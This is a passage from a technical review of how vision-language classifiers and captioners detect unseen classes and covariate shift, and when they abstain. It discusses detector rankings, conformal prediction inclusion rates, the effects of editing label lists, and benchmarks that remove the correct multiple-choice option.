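The ranking of detectors of unseen classes also changes from one dataset to another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on 17 datasets, using CLIP with each dataset's class names as the label list. The table shows the share of images from outside the listed classes that each detector accepts when its threshold keeps 95% of the images from listed classes. NegLabel uses WordNet words that are far in meaning from the class names as decoys.

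| Listed classes | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68% | 75% | 96% | 47% |
| 200 bird species | 77% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87% | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 35% | 24% | 0% | 70% |
| Sketches of objects | 88% | 97% | 56% | 42% |

Each of the seven detectors accepted more than 80% of the outside images for at least one dataset. In a separate comparison of five detectors, De la Jara and colleagues changed only the vision-language model, and a different detector performed best in 7 of 13 cases.

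They trace the reversals to two kinds of evidence in the logits. "Level" is how well the best label fits the image, and "sharpness" is how far that label stands out from the rest. Suppose one image has logits of 30, 27 and 20, and another has 25, 22 and 15. The second image fits every label less well, but MSP and the margin each give both images the same score because they depend only on differences between logits. The maximum logit separates the two images, but it can't distinguish an image with one strong match from an image with several equally strong ones.

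This explains the result for birds. A picture of a listed bird often fits several similar species, so sharpness is low, but it fits all of them better than most outside images do. Sharpness is more informative for ImageNet. The study didn't include the margin, but the margin probably has the same problem as MSP when the listed species are similar.

The number of labels also affects how the scores rank. When De la Jara and colleagues gave CLIP random subsets of ImageNet's classes, the maximum logit fell further behind a sharpness-based score as the subsets grew. One likely reason is that each added class name gives an image from outside the label set another chance to match strongly. A detector that works well with 50 class names may therefore be a poor choice with 1,000.

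NegLabel failed for a different reason. The decoy words it selected for CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits overlapped by about 90% with those it selected for ImageNet. These words improved detection on ImageNet but made it worse on the other two.

These figures don't translate directly into selective risk, because keeping 95% of the listed-class images means keeping many that the classifier gets wrong. When CLIP confuses a bird with a similar species, this test counts a low margin against the score, even though abstaining would be right. In some of the tests, the "outside" images could also show listed classes. The study is good evidence that detector rankings don't transfer, but weaker evidence about which selector an operator should use.

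### When combining scores helps

De la Jara and colleagues respond by combining a detector's score, the level and the sharpness. They convert each into a percentile among 1,000 unlabelled images of listed classes and use the lowest of the three. An image at the 80th percentile on the detector's score, the 70th on sharpness and the 3rd on level gets a combined score of 0.03.

On five benchmark tasks with CLIP, this made the choice of detector matter much less. The gap between the best and worst of five detectors in the average share of outside images accepted fell from 30 percentage points to 3. But the method carried over only partly to two other vision-language models. When De la Jara and colleagues applied it to a sharpness-based detector, the average result improved for both models, although five of the ten individual results got worse.

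Covariate shift could also make it reject images that the classifier has named correctly, such as a badger in fog, because one unusual percentile is enough for rejection.

Adding another signal to a confidence score can also hurt when nothing has shifted. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on ordinary images from the same dataset. One selector used logistic regression to combine MSP with the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Another used logistic regression to combine these two signals with the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class.

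| Score | AURC (hundredths) | Mistakes among the 5,000 most trusted answers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.86 | 8 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.86 | 8 |
| Distance | 1.85 | 48 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 1.36 | 34 |

Gogulapati suggests that most confident answers have almost identical MSP and entropy values, so even a noisy distance can reorder them. The experiment used one dataset, one training run and a very simple distance, so it doesn't contradict Heng and Soh's results. But it shows that adding a second score can make the detection of ordinary mistakes less accurate, and an operator has to weigh that loss against any gain on unseen classes.

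Heng and Soh's combinations avoid this loss in most of their tests, probably because the Δ scores also use examples of past mistakes. But the weights don't transfer between models. When they combined Δ-KNN with the margin, they multiplied the margin by 10 for CLIP, 0.5 for EVA and 0.05 for the review classifier.

### What an operator can carry over

Of the simple scores, the margin transfers best between the two shifts. It is best or close to best under both in tests by Heng and Soh and by Liang and colleagues, and it needs no training images. It is weakest on unseen classes that resemble only one name on the list, like the fox that CLIP classifies as a dog with high confidence. Distance scores can help with unseen classes, but their success depends heavily on the classifier's features. Combining the margin with a Δ score is worth trying when the operator has enough labelled examples, although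 the gain may be small.

An operator still has to check the choice on local data, and Gogulapati's method shows how many labels that takes. It accepts a rule (a score with a threshold) only if the labelled sample shows with 95% confidence that the error rate among answered images is below a target. If the target is 5% and a single rule, fixed in advance, makes no mistakes on the sample, 59 answered images are enough, because a rule with a 5% error rate has less than a 5% chance of getting all 59 right.

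Comparing more rules takes more labels because it raises the chance that one passes by luck. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, which raises the minimum number of labelled images from 59 to 171. With 250 labelled images, a score would have to rank at least 68% of them above its first mistake. MSP and entropy met the 5% target with that sample, but neither distance alone nor the three-part combination did. Comparing only two scores with 21 thresholds each would lower the minimum to 132 images.

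It therefore helps to choose two or three candidate scores before looking at the labels. The sample also has to come from the data the system will receive in use, because a different mix of missing classes and changed appearances can change whether the margin or the distance performs better.

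## Which shift do systems meet with fixed, adjustable or unlimited labels?

The mix of covariate and semantic shift depends largely on who writes the label list and how much they know about future images. A hospital or wildlife survey may have to use a list that someone else fixed in advance. With a CLIP-style model, the operator can choose the labels, while a captioning model has no list.

### When the list is fixed

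Moving a wildlife camera to another valley changes the background and light, and the camera may also photograph species that are not in the label set. A hospital that buys a skin classifier with seven diagnoses faces both kinds of change. Its cameras and patients change how the listed diseases look, and occasionally a patient has a disease outside those seven.

Covariate shift often causes more mistakes than semantic shift, because a change in appearance can affect every picture from a new site, while a rare unlisted disease affects very few. But it doesn't necessarily cause more harm. Suppose a new scanner raises the error rate on listed diseases from 10% to 15%, and one patient in 1,000 has an unlisted disease. The scanner adds about 50 mistakes per 1,000 patients and the unlisted disease adds one. The two do equal harm if that one mistake is 50 times as bad as each of the others.

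Images from a new site can also look very different without causing extra mistakes. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on 1.6 million pathology image-text pairs, on Camelyon17 with two text prompts, one for tumour and one for normal tissue. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and two others, each with a different scanner, represented new customers.

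On two of the four measures, images from both new hospitals were about 25 times as far from the reference images as random batches of the reference images were. On a third measure, the difference was about 130 times the normal variation for the first hospital and about 270 times for the second. Yet the AUROC for telling tumour from normal tissue fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose slightly at the second, whose images had shifted more.

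Guan and Zhou therefore suggest monitoring the model's average confidence, which needs no labels. They compute it as twice the average distance of the tumour probability from 0.5. Average confidence fell by 0.05–0.06 at the hospital where AUROC dropped and rose by about 0.1 at the other. This is encouraging, but the 20 batches from each hospital are samples of the same images, so there are only two data points.

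Missing classes could also mislead such a monitor, since deleting "fox" from the invented list raised the model's confidence in a wrong answer. Guan and Zhou's test avoids this problem because everything that isn't tumour counts as normal, so no class can be missing.

### When the average hides a disease

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible names, decides which ones to include as follows:

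1. For each of a set of labelled calibration images, compute how badly the right name fits, for example 1 minus its softmax probability.
2. Sort these scores. With 99 images and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new image, include every name whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The set therefore includes the correct label at least 90% of the time. Papers on conformal prediction call this rate "coverage", but "inclusion rate" avoids confusion with the fraction of inputs that a system answers, which is also called coverage.

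The guarantee applies only to the average over all images. If nine equally common classes have an inclusion rate of 95% and a tenth has 10%, the average is still 86.5%. Sharma and Dutta found an average of about 86% on sketches, but the rate for the worst class was zero. The easy sketches kept the average up. When a model's top answer was right, the set included the right name 97–99% of the time, compared with 65–75% when it was wrong.

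Enlarging the sets by raising the target from 90% to 99.9% lifted CLIP's worst class only to 31%, even though the sets then averaged 453 of the 1,000 names. Tuning a separate cut-off for each class on photographs didn't help, because the classes that are hard in photographs mostly differ from those that are hard in sketches.

Cut-offs tuned on labelled sketches helped, but they need many labels. The 90% rule needs at least nine sketches per class. With five, the cut-off would be the sixth-smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only safe set contains all 1,000 names. Even with 15 per class, or 15,000 in all, the worst class reached only 50–55%.

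Such failures can occur without any shift. On ordinary photographs of 196 car models, CLIP's inclusion rate was 90% on average but 18% for its worst class. Covariate shift adds to existing differences in difficulty between classes and changes which classes are hardest.

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, found the same problem in dermatology. They set the cut-offs on HAM10000, a skin-image collection, and tested four frozen models on two outside collections. One existing method adapts the cut-off to similar images. With BiomedCLIP, a medical CLIP-style model, its average inclusion rate on the ISIC 2019 collection was 96%, but the rate for actinic keratosis, a lesion caused by sun damage, was only 77%. Its sets contained 5.95 of the seven diagnoses on average, so random sets of that size would have included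 actinic keratosis about 85% of the time.

Their own method, CALCoDe, first uses held-out HAM10000 images to find classes with low inclusion rates. It then uses separate images to set a looser cut-off for those classes, and defers cases that look too different from familiar ones. CALCoDe raised the inclusion rate for actinic keratosis to 97%, but it deferred 20% of the cases, and for the rest it returned an average of 6.27 of the seven possible diagnoses.

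The second collection, PAD-UFES-20, contains clinical photographs instead of images taken through a dermatoscope. With BiomedCLIP, CALCoDe deferred 83% of these cases and returned nearly all five possible diagnoses for the others, so its inclusion rate of 99.7% is almost useless to a doctor. Akhtar and Tanveer acknowledge that adjusting the cut-offs can't recover distinctions that the model's features don't contain. Both tests use fixed lists of diagnoses and measure inclusion only for diseases on them, so they can't show what happens to a patient with an unlisted disease.

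### When the operator chooses the names

An operator who can edit the list can add only the labels that someone foresees needing. Suppose 4% of a camera's pictures show unlisted foxes and badgers, which the operator could have predicted, and 1% show escaped pets, which no one foresaw. Adding foxes and badgers to the list cuts u from 5% to 1%. Because no one foresaw the escaped pets, the operator has no example pictures for checking whether the threshold would catch them.

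Editing the label list also changes the scores. Suppose CLIP gives a picture of a puma logits of 30 for "puma", 26 for "bobcat" and 22 for "deer". Someone then adds "cougar", another name for the same animal, and its logit is 29.9.

| Score | Before | After adding "cougar" |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Margin | 4 | 0.1 |
| Maximum logit | 30 | 30 |
| Energy (sign reversed) | 30.02 | 30.65 |

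Adding the new name nearly halved the top probability, although the picture and its match with "puma" did not change. With an MSP threshold of 0.8, the system now abstains where it used to answer. A thousand irrelevant names with logits of 20 would have lowered MSP only to 0.94. The energy score rises when names are added, so a threshold set for the old list could accept more wrong answers. If the operator knows that the two names are synonyms, adding their probabilities gives 0.99, which solves the problem for this picture.

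Sharma and Dutta measured how well a threshold set on a short list of labels carries over to a longer one. They set the threshold using 250 of ImageNet's class names, then added the other 750. Every test image belonged to one of the original 250 classes, so the correct name was always available. They scored each name as 1 minus its softmax probability, so a name was included when its probability was high enough. The share of images whose correct name was included fell from 90% to 78–80%. Adding names lowers the softmax probability of the original ones, so a selector with a fixed maximum softmax probability (MSP) threshold faces the same problem.

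The drop was 4–5 points when the original list had 500 names and less than 2 points when it had 750. Since the final list always had 1,000 names, these results reflect both the number of names added and the size of the original list.

Another score, APS, was much more stable, losing at most 3.7 points. It adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down to the candidate name, and includes that name if the total is low enough. For "puma", the total falls from 0.98 to 0.52 when "cougar" joins the list, which makes "puma" easier to include. Recalculating the cut-off with all 1,000 names restored the inclusion rate to about 90% for both scores, but an operator would need labelled images to do this after each major change to the list.

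### When the model writes its own answer

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides vision-language tasks into three levels. The first is classification with a finite list of labels. The second is choosing between very similar descriptions, such as a girl walking a cat and a girl walking a dog. The third is writing text, as in captioning, where any sentence is a possible answer, so unlike the first two it has no list that an image could fall outside.

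The puma problem is worse at this level because a model can describe the same thing in many ways. The probability of any one wording can be low even when the total probability of all wordings with that meaning is high. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) therefore asked some models whether their own answers were correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the selector score. With a 10% limit on errors, BLIP2 could answer only 3% of the questions in A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images that also require outside knowledge.

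They then had the system generate and answer related questions about the image and look for supporting evidence before abstaining. This raised coverage to 24%, but the error rate was 14%, above the limit. With a 20% limit, coverage rose from 22% to 37%, and the error rate stayed within it, at 16%.

Sarkar and colleagues use a separate CLIP-style model to check the answer. The simplest check is the cosine similarity between the image and the caption, but similarities that mean "good match" for one subject may not for another. Their improved method needs no training:

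1. Search a large collection of captioned images for those most similar to the new one.
2. Average the text vectors of their captions, giving more weight to closer matches. The result is a rough estimate of what the right caption should look like.
3. Measure how similar the model's caption is to this average.
4. Swap the nouns in the caption to make altered versions, and measure those too. The final score compares the original caption with the altered ones through a softmax.

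For classification and matching, the other available answers replace the altered captions. The table gives AURCs in hundredths, where lower is better. The answers are the same in both columns, so any improvement comes from better ranking.

| Task | Image–text similarity | With retrieval and alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| Flickr30K captions | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Flower species | 7.4 | 6.3 |
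| Pet breeds | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Matching similar descriptions (SugarCrepe) | 7.8 | 6.2 |

A caption counts as an error if its similarity to a reference caption is below a fixed level. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed.) A separate test of the method's parts starts from an AURC of 16.0 on COCO instead of 13.6, although the setup should be the same, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

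The method doesn't need a fixed list of labels, but the operator still has to anticipate what kind of inputs the system will receive. When Sarkar and colleagues searched a collection of flower pictures to check answers about pets, the AURC was 22.8, worse than with no search. When they searched a collection of pet pictures instead, it was 7.6.

If a model describes a fox as "a dog in the snow", the altered captions, like decoy names, can expose the mistake only if one of them fits the fox better than the model's description.

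Sarkar and colleagues also tested captions that Qwen-2.5-VL, a general model, wrote for chest X-rays. On the CheXpert dataset, searching a general collection reduced the AURC only from 26.4 to 25.2, while searching chest X-rays reduced it to 13.7. The model could write anything, but each reference caption was "An image of" followed by a class label, so a finite list still determined which captions were right.

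### Removing the right option

Prompts often give large text-generating models a list of answer options, which makes the label set finite again. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions about videos. In one version they added "None of the above", in another they told models that they could reject every option, and in a third they gave no hint.

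On the Video-MME benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, got 69% of the original questions right. On the altered questions, it chose "None of the above" 34% of the time, rejected every option 44% of the time when the instructions allowed it, and did so only 2.4% of the time without a hint. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) also objects that many tests of unanswerable questions offer an explicit "unanswerable" option, which measures how models judge a question when prompted rather than whether they would abstain by themselves.

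Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model, choose "None of the above" 48% of the time, up from 17%. It also cut accuracy on the original questions from 67% to 64% and lengthened the average response from 8 tokens to more than 1,000. Showing models more frames of each video made them more accurate on the original questions but less likely to choose "None of the above" when the right option was missing.

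How closely the remaining options resemble the right one also matters. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "None of the above" for 3% of bird questions when the options only described the birds, and for 20% when the options also named them. When the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, it chose correctly almost every time. CLIP-style models likewise have much more trouble detecting unlisted classes when similar classes are on the list.

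A model may pick a wrong option because it doesn't know the answer. To rule this out, Kim and Jung (*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, 2026) retested large language models on text-only mathematics questions that each model had answered correctly in every original run. They removed the right option, told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and set a penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Wrong option chosen on questions it had reliably solved |
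|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78% | 46% |

Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The explicit instruction mattered more, and without it Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option about 32% of the time. On questions from a wider range of subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 13% in mathematics. These tests involve no images, but they show that a model can reliably solve a question and still fail to reject a list of options that lacks the answer.

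Different kinds of unanswerable question may need different remedies. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to make a vision-language model abstain more appropriately by adjusting a few internal features linked to abstaining and answering. This worked best when the image or the answer options didn't fit the question. It helped less when only the right answer was missing from the options, perhaps because nothing else about such a question is odd.

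Removing the answer options can help models abstain when a question is unanswerable. In *VisionTrap* (2025), GPT-4o abstained on 57% of one group of unanswerable image questions with options and 89% without them. But LLaVA, an older open model, went from answering everything to answering nothing, so a higher abstention rate doesn't always mean better judgement.

### What "unseen class" means without a list

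If a model can write any answer, no class is missing from its list, so under the list-based definition u is zero and semantic shift can't occur. Heng and Soh's claim that most shifts are covariate is then true by definition, but the model can still mistake an okapi for a zebra.

The model may make that mistake because it has no concept of an okapi, or because it can recognise one but still writes the more common word. An operator can check by asking whether the picture shows an okapi, then asking the same question about pictures of zebras and giraffes, in case the model answers yes to everything. If it answers correctly in all cases, its problem is producing the name. OODBench's questions always supply the name, so they test only recognition.

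Training, rather than a list, limits a free-form model's vocabulary, so "unseen" again means a class missing from the training data. A free-form model may be at a disadvantage with very new things. A user can add a product released last week to CLIP's list, and CLIP may match the name to a picture using the product's shape or the words on its packaging. A captioning model that wasn't trained on the name can't write it unless the name appears in the prompt or the picture.

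### How often each shift occurs

The experiments can't show how often each shift occurs in practice, because the researchers chose the mix of shifts. For example, the two new hospitals in Guan and Zhou's study produced very different images, but they also used different scanners from those at the reference hospitals.

Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed that 655 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images show something outside the 1,000 listed classes, and they couldn't settle another 980. That puts u roughly between 1.3% and 3.3%, assuming that the earlier relabelling project missed no others. People had selected these images to fit the list. Images from a camera that photographs whatever walks past aren't selected this way, so their u could easily be higher.

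The studies discussed here give no comparable figure for wildlife cameras or rare diseases. Noda and colleagues chose which 90 animal classes to leave out, and Akhtar and Tanveer didn't test unlisted diseases. Hospitals and wildlife survey teams may well have made such counts from their own records.

Covariate shifts are even harder to count, because appearance changes by degrees and almost any new picture differs a little from the old ones, whereas a class is either on the list or not, apart from disputes over names. Comparing the mistakes that each shift causes is more practical. If an operator checks 300 randomly chosen pictures and finds no missing classes, u is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the system gets about 20% of those pictures wrong, the sample gives its error rate to within about 4.5 points. Subtracting the error rate on the original test images then gives a rough estimate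 of how much the changed appearance has raised the error rate, as long as the mix of classes is similar.
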